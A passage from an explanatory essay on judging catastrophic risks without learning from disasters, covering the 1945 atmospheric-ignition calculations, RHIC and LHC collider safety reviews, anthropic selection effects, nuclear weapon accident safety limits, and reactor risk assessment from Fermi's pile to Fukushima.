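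The three were less confident in their conclusion than this suggests. They allowed a distant possibility that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and they thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, without being told why. As Wiescher and Langanke recount, the nuclei fused less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, studied what ignition would require. They found that an ocean could burn if it had twenty times its real share of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton bomb went off in it.

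Bethe (1946) made a separate case to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He estimated that a bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at the star's temperature, the most likely reactions would release energy at least 10^26 times too slowly to replace the heat lost as radiation. He thought this went only a little beyond existing knowledge, because the nuclei would move more slowly than those physicists already studied in the laboratory.

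Bethe also pointed out that stars contain all the common elements of air and water. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, stars would already have used them up. He regarded this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' ideas about the temperature inside a star were partly theoretical.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the passage in which Compton told her he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above about three in a million. He said the calculated chance was slightly lower.

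Bethe rejected this in 1976, after another physicist repeated the number. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, in a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He also wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He had spoken less firmly soon after the war, when Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

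The physicist Adrian Kent looked into the conflict while writing about later experiments. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reports that the 1946 paper contains no estimate of the chance of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton lived for another three years and never corrected Buck's account. Ball is more suspicious of the interview, since many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

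There is very little reason to believe that anyone calculated a risk of three in a million. It is more plausible that Compton named the figure as the highest risk he would accept, which doesn't contradict Bethe, who was talking about physics. That limit was not strict for a risk to the whole planet. AI Impacts multiplies it by the world population of 1945, about 2.3 billion, and gets an expected 7,000 deaths.

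### Experiments that nature has already run

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, was built to collide gold nuclei at record energies. In July 1999, a year before it opened, *Scientific American* published the physicist Frank Wilczek's answer to a reader's letter about black holes. Wilczek also raised "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making something else, called strangelets. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of collider risks, describes how this remark set off public alarm, although Wilczek had also called a disaster "not plausible". Brookhaven's director commissioned a safety review, which Wilczek wrote with three others.

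*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, examines three feared disasters. A black hole was the easiest to dismiss, because gravity between particles at RHIC would be at least 10^22 times too weak to form one. Another fear was that empty space might not be in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could tip it into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

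Jaffe and colleagues focused mostly on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow, and might continue until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged one would be harmless, because it would gather electrons and behave like an odd atom. A disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, the collider could make them, and their preferred charge were negative. Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt every one of these conditions. They noted, for example, that a cold, fragile strangelet would be unlikely to form in the heat of a collision.

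They also had an argument that depended less on the theory of quarks. The Moon has survived about five billion years of cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, striking its bare surface. They estimated that cosmic-ray iron has hit lunar iron about 10^28 times at the energies of an earlier Brookhaven accelerator, while RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

How much this proves depends on which lunar collisions count as similar enough. Jaffe and colleagues worked out four cases, allowing for strangelets that would break up before coming to rest:

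| Lunar collisions that count as similar to RHIC's | Highest chance of disaster in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|
| iron on iron, at the earlier accelerator's energy | 2 × 10^−11 |
| iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10^−5 |
| gold or similar on iron, at the earlier accelerator's energy | 2 × 10^−6 |
| gold or similar on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1, which is no limit at all |

Natural collisions that more closely resemble the experiment are rarer, so the Moon's survival is weaker evidence that they are safe. Jaffe and colleagues relied on the first row because theory suggested that iron was nearly as good as gold for making strangelets, and that lower energies were better than higher ones. Someone who distrusts the theory has to rely on the last row, which provides no evidence of safety.

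Strangelets made on the Moon and at RHIC could also differ in speed. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet it produces continues at nearly the speed of light and probably shatters against the next nucleus. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore studied the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet made there would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and would then convert the star to strange matter in an explosion like a supernova.

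Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues argued that if strangelets were adding another 50% to that rate, it would conflict with what astronomers know about supernovae. This limits the chance of making a strangelet to less than 10^−19 per RHIC collision. They did not give a figure for the whole experiment, but Jaffe and colleagues multiplied this limit by 2 × 10^11 collisions to get 2 × 10^−8, or one in 50 million.

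This limit has a gap too. A strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, would decay harmlessly in space yet have time to start growing at RHIC. Kent (2000) examined such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that observation alone could not provide an entirely satisfactory limit under worst-case assumptions. They thought those assumptions were contrived and based their case on theory.

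### How small is small enough?

Kent objected to the claim that these limits were reassuring by themselves, though he did not think RHIC was likely to destroy anything. With six billion people alive, a limit of one in 50 million allows an expected 120 deaths. Hardly anyone would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. On the usual principle that people should avoid large losses at least as carefully as small ones, a one-in-50-million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as killing those 120 for certain. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

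Some of the reassurances were mistaken. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at the highest rate their limit allowed, RHIC would produce one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, which means about a 63% chance of disaster. In the first version of their review, the Brookhaven physicists described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the phrase after Kent's criticism and declined to say what limit would be acceptable.

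In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that even the published figures are generous. The Brookhaven physicists had set each limit at the level where cosmic rays would have made an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of escaping. Each limit would have to be three times as high to reach the 95% confidence used in the rule of three.

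Kent derived his own standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people until it was below one in a million per year. If a typical accident kills five people, the rules tolerate five millionths of an expected death per year. An experiment that could kill all six billion people would meet the same limit only if its chance of doing so were below about 10^−15 per year. Kent wanted the risk to be far lower than that.

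Kent then added people not yet born. If ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each, and humanity lasts for another billion years, the loss is 10^17 lives, about ten million times the present population. This lowers the ceiling to 10^−22 per year. He admitted that this step was controversial, since it is unclear who suffers the loss when people never exist.

Several objections to Kent's limits have some merit. The limits ignore the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. Kent accepted this in part, but replied that a risk can be worth taking without being negligible, and the public had been told the risk was negligible. Some people at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven suggested comparing the collider's risk with that of asteroids, which have perhaps a 10^−9 chance per year of causing extinction. Kent answered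 that an industry could hardly excuse killing 10,000 people a year by noting that far more die of natural causes.

His criticism refutes the claim that the cosmic-ray limits were enough, but, as he said himself, it does not affect the theoretical case. An upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it, and everything in both papers is consistent with a true risk of zero. His standard is also very hard to meet from observation. The best lunar limit is 2 × 10^−12 per year, 2,000 times too weak to meet the milder version of that standard.

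### The next collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the same questions at higher energies. Dar and colleagues had already warned that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions of lead nuclei. In 2008 John Ellis and four colleagues published CERN's main assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They calculated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

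The main worry this time was microscopic black holes, which some speculative theories allowed. Again, natural ones would move fast and pass straight through the Earth, while a few made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay. In a companion paper, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole. If these black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would already have destroyed very old dense stars that astronomers can still see.

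In assessing the risk from strangelets, Ellis and colleagues had several years of results from RHIC, which the 1999 reviewers had lacked. The particles RHIC produced fitted thermal models in which strangelets were very unlikely to form, and those models predicted even fewer strangelets at the LHC. RHIC had therefore served as a milder trial for the LHC, but it had needed its own safety argument before anyone could run it.

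### The trouble with having survived

The survival of the stars and the Moon is better evidence of safety than the survival of the Earth, because people would still be here to see it if strangelets were destroying distant stars. Nobody would be left to observe the Earth's destruction, which is the selection effect that Bostrom described for extinction.

This selection effect matters most for the collapse of empty space. Jaffe and colleagues relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who estimated that about 10^47 comparable cosmic-ray collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by that number gives a risk of 2 × 10^−36. But we would not exist to make this calculation if any of those cosmic-ray collisions had triggered a collapse.

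In *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom got around this by using the date of the Earth's formation as evidence instead of its survival. If collapses were so common that a typical region of space lasted only 100 million years, the share of regions still intact would fall by a factor of about 22,000 every billion years. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that had formed very early, because hardly any later planets would survive long enough to produce observers. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, when many similar planets were already old, and such a late date would be extremely unlikely if collapses were common.

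Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate of when planets form to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. They cautiously assumed that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, which put the accelerators' risk below about 10^−12 per year. This limit was more than twenty orders of magnitude weaker than it would have been without correcting for the selection effect, and it was a thousand times too high to meet Kent's milder standard.

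Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom extended the idea to less complete disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Imagine a thousand planets, each with a 50% chance of a huge impact or eruption, and suppose such an event prevents intelligent life from appearing nine times out of ten. The 500 planets that escape the event all develop observers, but only 50 of the other 500 do. The event is therefore in the geological record of 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%. Observers who judged the danger from their planets' past would put it at 9% instead of 50%. The deadlier the event, the less evidence of it survivors will find, and the three called this missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

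Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that the shadow does not bias our estimates in the way survivorship bias does. The answer depends largely on whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Suppose that the chance of the event is either 50% or 1%, and that the inhabitants find no trace of it. If they take their existence for granted, a clean record has a 91% chance in the dangerous case and a 99.9% chance in the safer one, so it is almost useless for telling the two apart. If they count their existence as evidence, the relevant chance is that the planet would both escape the event and produce them, which in this example is 50% in the dangerous case and 99% in the safer one. The shadow then disappears, because the record favours the safer case by about two to one, just as it would for an immortal observer watching from outside.

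Philosophers have not settled that question, but it may matter less in practice than it seems. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated from our species' 200,000 years of survival that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They tested several models of survivorship bias and found it unlikely to change the result much. They also warned that this limit does not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, including any new technology.

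### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion does so only on the assumption that the calculation is right. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the real chance has to include the possibility of a mistake. Let a be the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, f the chance that it contains a serious flaw, and b the chance of disaster if it does. Then

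chance of disaster = a × (1 − f) + b × f

Suppose a is 10^−9, and f and b are both 10^−3. The first term is just under 10^−9 and the second is 10^−6, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the argument's figure. Improving the calculation so that a falls to 10^−12, or even to zero, makes almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

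Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to suggest that serious flaws affect at least roughly one paper in a thousand. The flaw may lie in the underlying theory, in the model built on it, or in the arithmetic. Estimating b is much harder. A mistake in a paper about strangelets does not make strangelets dangerous, and one could reasonably think that b is far below one in a thousand for a danger that nobody has any positive reason to expect. The example therefore doesn't show that RHIC carried a one-in-a-million risk, but it does show why nobody should quote the one-in-a-billion figure alone, and why Bethe's "simply impossible" could not settle the question of risk in 1945.

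The United States exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons and got 15, according to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as nearly inert. But fast neutrons in the explosion also split the lithium-7, which made far more tritium than the designers had planned for. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that year.

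The Bravo designers were some of the most experienced in the world, working with known physics, and they had left out one reaction. The ignition argument also relied on a list of reactions, so it could have had the same flaw. But the Bravo team was estimating the most likely yield, so the true yield could be higher or lower, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were calculating an upper limit and deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. An error of a factor of two and a half would hardly have weakened their case, because a bomb heated the surrounding air to only about a hundred-thousandth of the temperature at which the margin became thin.

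A second argument for safety can increase confidence more than improving the first, if the two are unlikely to fail together. But they may share a mistake, as separately written versions of a program can. Kent raised this problem for RHIC, where physicists needed theories about strangelets to interpret the Moon's survival.

### What the physicists had to go on

Scientists could use theory in these cases largely because the experiments stayed close to known laws. Bethe extrapolated to lower energies than physicists normally studied, but he used quantum mechanics, which had passed every test in that range. The strangelet question was harder because nobody could calculate the properties of strange matter with much confidence. The reviewers argued that several separate theoretical expectations would all have to be wrong before anything dangerous could happen.

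Similar events had also occurred in nature an enormous number of times, in places where people could see the results. This evidence makes up for a weakness in theory, because reactions in stars and cosmic-ray collisions happen whether or not anyone has thought of them. If Bethe had overlooked a way for nitrogen to burn at a million degrees, observations of stars would probably have revealed it. The reviewers, in turn, used the laws of physics to judge which natural collisions were similar enough to count, and found that collisions on the Moon were a poor stand-in for two beams meeting head-on.

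Neither kind of support automatically applies to the next experiment. Bethe wrote that a detailed new analysis would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb. AI Impacts notes that the biologists who began to worry about recombinant DNA in the 1970s did not understand their subject well enough to calculate the risk.

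## How are nuclear weapons and reactors made safe without learning from disasters?

There are no natural examples of a hydrogen bomb in a fire or a power reactor losing its cooling water, so nuclear engineers had no natural evidence comparable to the Moon's long exposure to cosmic rays. They had to produce their own evidence, mostly by testing parts and calculating how the parts would behave together. They also learned from accidents, some of which they had expected never to see.

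### Bombs that fell by accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute with minor damage and the other broke apart, according to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), an introduction to warhead safety from Sandia National Laboratories. The conventional explosive did not go off in either bomb. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The bomb with the parachute had other safety devices, but falling out of the aircraft had operated them much as a deliberate drop would have.

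In December 1964, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons caught fire on an icy runway in Indiana. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Two years later, another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs and contaminated the sea ice.

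The United States stopped keeping armed bombers constantly in the air the day after the Thule crash. Less than eight weeks later, Carl Walske, chairman of the military committee that oversaw nuclear weapons, sent the Atomic Energy Commission numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, and those limits still apply.

The United States learned weapon safety partly by trial and error, but none of the accidents produced a nuclear explosion, the disaster it feared most.

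### One in a million, one in a billion

The current limits appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosive, which a crash might set off at a single point. Under the limit for "one-point safety", the chance that this produces a nuclear yield greater than that of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Designers must achieve this through the weapon's basic design, without relying on an added safety device.

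The other limits cover premature nuclear explosions caused by faulty components:

| Situation of the warhead | Highest permitted chance |
|---|---|
| normal storage and operation, before launch | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| abnormal conditions, before launch | 1 in a million per exposure or accident |
| after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

Abnormal conditions are those in which nobody expects the weapon to keep working, such as a fuel fire or a lightning strike. The figures exclude deliberate misuse. To prevent that, the manual relies on rules, such as requiring at least two authorised people at any operation, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other.

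Counting accidents cannot show that weapons meet these limits. Wolfgang puts the number of US nuclear weapon accidents at 32, none with a nuclear explosion. By the rule of three, that record shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a nuclear explosion per accident is below about 9%, which is some 90,000 times the per-accident limit. The bound should be higher still, because some of the early accidents involved weapons without their nuclear material inside. The United States has built roughly 70,000 warheads, and even if all of them had finished their service without an accidental explosion, the record would support a limit of only about 1 in 23,000 per lifetime, compared with the official limit of one in a billion.

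### Making a broken weapon harmless

Wolfgang calls a safety device that fails only once in a million accidents "almost impossible to verify", because engineers would have to test far more copies than the weapons programme would ever make. Designers therefore put two devices in series, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing. About 3,000 tests without a failure can support that figure for each device, and if the failures are independent, both devices fail once in a million accidents.

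Like the redundant software that Butler and Finelli studied, the two devices may not fail independently. Suppose that one accident in 100,000 defeats both at once, in a way nobody foresaw. The combined chance of failure is then 11 in a million, eleven times the limit, and engineers could not detect such shared failures by testing each device separately 3,000 times. At Goldsboro, a single event had operated several devices.

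In the years after Thule, Sandia's engineers stopped designing against a list of particular accidents and adopted three general principles. They isolate the parts that could start a detonation from stray energy. They make the weapon respond only to signals that an accident is unlikely to produce. They also include a vital part that breaks permanently in an accident before the barriers around it fail, so the weapon can't explode. Wolfgang compares this last idea to a fire sprinkler, in which a small plug melts and releases the water long before the fire could damage the steel head.

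Engineers can learn which of two parts fails first in a fire by heating them. If one fails well before the other and the engineers understand why, they can learn more from a modest number of tests than from decades of accident statistics. They still have to judge whether the parts would fail in the same order in a different fire, or after a crash has damaged the weapon. Wolfgang thinks that general principles may protect against accidents that engineers have not imagined. This is plausible, but nobody can quantify the protection.

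The manual forbids deliberately exposing a real weapon to abnormal conditions. Flight tests instead use units that look and behave like weapons but contain no nuclear explosive. Someone could mistake a real weapon for a test unit, so before each test staff must check the seals, look for distinguishing features and measure the radiation. A similar mistake happened in 2007, when ground staff loaded the wrong missiles and an American crew unknowingly flew six real nuclear warheads across the country.

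Other tests use mock weapons. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) reports that Sandia recently used rockets to slam a new weapons transporter into a barrier. It was the second and last full-scale crash test, and the engineers plan to use the data to simulate many other crashes.

Independent groups drawn from the armed services and other agencies then study each weapon system throughout its life to find what the designers missed. The services must update the system's safety rules at least every five years. According to the manual, even all these measures "do not provide absolute assurance". Setting the limits also did not ensure that existing weapons met them. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from around 1990, reported that most weapons then in the arsenal would need to be modified or retired, and that some still lacked enough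 data for a credible safety analysis.

### Certifying weapons without exploding them

For decades the United States could also test its weapons by exploding them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official total as 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992. Dozens of them were safety experiments, in which engineers set off a device in a way that should have produced little or no nuclear yield. One in December 1957 had a yield equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT. Because it took place in the Nevada desert, it gave engineers a useful warning about the design without the disaster that the same explosion would have caused at an air base.

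Congress and President George H. W. Bush halted US nuclear tests in 1992. Since then the weapons laboratories have taken warheads apart to look for ageing, tested components, and run computer simulations that they check against the old test records. They also conduct "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had carried out 34 by May 2024. Each year the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report to the president and Congress on the weapons' condition.

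In the early 2000s the laboratories adopted a shared way to express their confidence, called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each stage in a weapon's operation, they estimate how far its performance exceeds the minimum needed and divide that margin by the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose a stage needs at least 100 units of some quantity, the simulation predicts 130, and the combined uncertainty is 15. The margin is 30 and the ratio is 2. If ageing lowers the prediction to 120 and raises the uncertainty to 20, the ratio falls to 1, and the laboratory has reason to repair the part or study it further.

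The calculation includes only uncertainties that somebody has recognised. Such an analysis before the Castle Bravo test would have missed the neglected lithium reaction. The present arsenal is protected from a similar surprise mainly because its designs come from the era of explosive testing, so the simulations rarely have to go far beyond recorded results. A design that departed from the tested ones would raise the same problem as Concorde. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts fear new warhead designs could lead to demands for explosive tests.

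Most of this work concerns whether a weapon would explode when someone wants it to. Showing that it would not explode by accident requires different evidence, much of it from barriers and switches that engineers can test without nuclear material.

### The argument over testing again

In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. He didn't say what that meant. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* lists three possible readings: full-scale underground explosions, very small ones, or more experiments without a nuclear explosion. Within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

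In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, went further and said the United States would return to testing, though not to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that he based this on alleged secret tests by China and Russia, including an explosion in China in June 2020. China called the charge "outright lies". The international body that monitors nuclear tests had found nothing that looked like a weapon test, but said its network can identify only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

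The people responsible for the weapons have not asked for explosive tests. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest finding that the arsenal is safe and reliable without them (Navy Times, 2026). That same week another State Department official declined to rule out full-scale underground explosions. In May the energy secretary said there was no need for explosive testing, but acknowledged that the president could choose it anyway (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026). In August Yeaw again defended preparations to resume testing (Defense Daily, *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

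Some experts argue that only explosions can verify ageing warheads. A few explosions would be weak statistical evidence, since ten successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. The measurements would be more useful, because they could confirm or contradict the simulations. Marvin Adams, who ran the weapons programme under President Biden, was confident that subcritical experiments and other tools could supply the necessary information, according to Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, has argued that renewed testing would help Russia and China more than the United States, which already has far more test data and better computers. Trump and Yeaw cite what rivals are doing as their reason for testing, and certifying that the warheads are reliable doesn't address that.

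### The first reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor in a squash court beneath the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It was a pile of graphite blocks and uranium with no cooling system and no radiation shield. Arthur Compton had approved the site without asking the university's president. A runaway reaction could have exposed people in the middle of a large city to radiation, but the physics of the reactor let Fermi approach the dangerous point in small steps.

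When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. Let k be the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, every chain dies out, and a single starting neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k^2 + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. A physicist who adds uranium and graphite layer by layer therefore sees the neutron count climb steeply well before the reaction can sustain itself. The inverse of the count falls towards zero as k approaches 1, and by plotting it Fermi's team could predict which layer would make the pile critical. They had already measured the materials in about thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction.

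They also knew that a small share of fission neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, appear after a delay of up to about a minute. While k is only slightly above 1, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly. On the day of the experiment k reached about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. Without delayed neutrons it would have doubled about every second.

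Rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, suppressed the reaction. Fermi had the last one pulled out a little at a time, and before each move he calculated where the counters would level off. If they had not matched his prediction, he would have known to stop. One safety rod was set to drop automatically, and it did so that morning because its trigger level was too low. Another hung from a rope, which a man with an axe was ready to cut, and three more men stood above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution over it. The reactor ran for a few minutes at about half a watt before Fermi shut it down.

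This was much safer than an ordinary full-exposure trial because a measurable signal came long before the danger, and the danger would have grown slowly enough for people to respond. Caution alone did not provide either advantage. If all the neutrons had appeared at once, people would have had very little time to use the axe, even with the same small steps.

### From distance to containment

At first the Americans relied on distance to protect people from reactor accidents. Goumri describes a 1950 rule that required an empty zone around each reactor with a radius of R = 0.01√P, where R is in miles and P is the reactor's power in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, roughly six billion times Fermi's half a watt, so the rule would require an empty zone extending 17 miles in every direction. Under that rule, nobody could build such plants near the cities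 that needed the electricity. By the mid-1950s regulators were accepting a strong containment building in place of distance.

They then had to decide which accidents the building must contain. Designers had to show that a plant could withstand the "maximum credible accident", typically one that a single fault or error could cause. Accidents that needed more than three or four independent faults might count as incredible. Clifford Beck, who led the work on the rules, admitted in 1959 that nobody could define a credible accident objectively, and that it was "never entirely assured that all potential accidents have been examined". Häfele later called this problem hypotheticality.

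Engineers tested parts of the problem separately where they could. In the 1960s, experiments showed that the zirconium cladding around reactor fuel could react violently with water at temperatures above about 1,200 °C. Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 then suggested that the emergency cooling system might be less reliable than previously assumed. Defenders of existing plants replied that the apparatus was too small to represent a real reactor. The small tests had given good reason for concern, but they were not enough to show how a real reactor would behave. A larger Idaho facility, with a working 50-megawatt reactor, began nuclear tests in 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted.

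Testing a complete plant has the opposite problem, because the result may apply only to that plant. Häfele recalled the debate about BORAX, a small reactor that American engineers deliberately destroyed in the Idaho desert in 1954, in an explosion stronger than they had predicted. He thought such a test was worth the expense only if extensive instruments recorded the conditions inside the reactor that explained its behavior. Engineers can use the recorded temperatures and pressures to correct a model they apply to many plants, so they learn more than just whether one plant survived.

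### Adding up the ways to fail

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study was the first to apply what is now called probabilistic risk assessment to reactor safety on a large scale. Analysts start with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree that branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. They then multiply the probabilities along each path to estimate how likely that path is.

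Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that the containment fails in one meltdown out of ten:

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | not needed | no meltdown | 990 in a million |
| fails | holds | meltdown, little radiation released | 9 in a million |
| fails | fails | meltdown, large release | 1 in a million |

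To estimate how often the emergency cooling fails, analysts use a second diagram, called a fault tree, to trace the failure back to individual pumps, valves and switches. Pumps and valves fail often enough across many industries for people to count the failures. These counts, which come from ordinary trial and error, help analysts estimate how likely a disaster is even if nobody has seen one.

The tree's estimates can be wrong if branches are missing or inaccurate. Suppose that one pipe break in 1,000 also cuts the power to both the emergency cooling and the containment's own safety equipment. That path adds one in a million per year to the chance of a meltdown and to the chance of a large release. The chance of a meltdown rises only from 10 to 11 in a million, but the chance of a large release doubles from one to two in a million.

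Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The summary of their study compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978, reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis found the method sound but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

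### What the reactors did

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that a signal to close had been sent to the valve, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Another instrument misled them into thinking there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radiation reached the public.

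The accident at Three Mile Island embarrassed regulators more than Rasmussen. They had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, while his study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received a warning.

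The world's power reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years and have had three accidents with severe core melting: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At Rasmussen's rate, there should have been about one. The chance of three or more would have been about 8%, so the record suggests, but does not prove, that his estimate was too low. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000 per reactor-year.

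Even that range depends on what one counts. Separately counting the three reactors that melted at Fukushima gives five meltdowns in all, but a single wave caused those three. Several early plants melted a small part of their fuel, and including them would raise the rate. Chernobyl's Soviet design was quite unlike those of the two American plants that Rasmussen's team analysed. After seventy years of nuclear power, there is still too little experience to firmly confirm or refute a risk of 1 in 20,000, and the makers of some new reactors calculate risks below one in a million.

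Fukushima showed that one event can disable many backup systems at once. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the backup generators started as planned. Then a wave roughly 14 metres high hit the plant, which was designed for less than 6, and flooding left only one of the site's 13 generators usable. An analyst who multiplied the generators' individual failure probabilities, treating the failures as independent, would have called this practically impossible. In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could strike the site, but it had not acted on the result in time.

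### A safety test that destroyed a reactor

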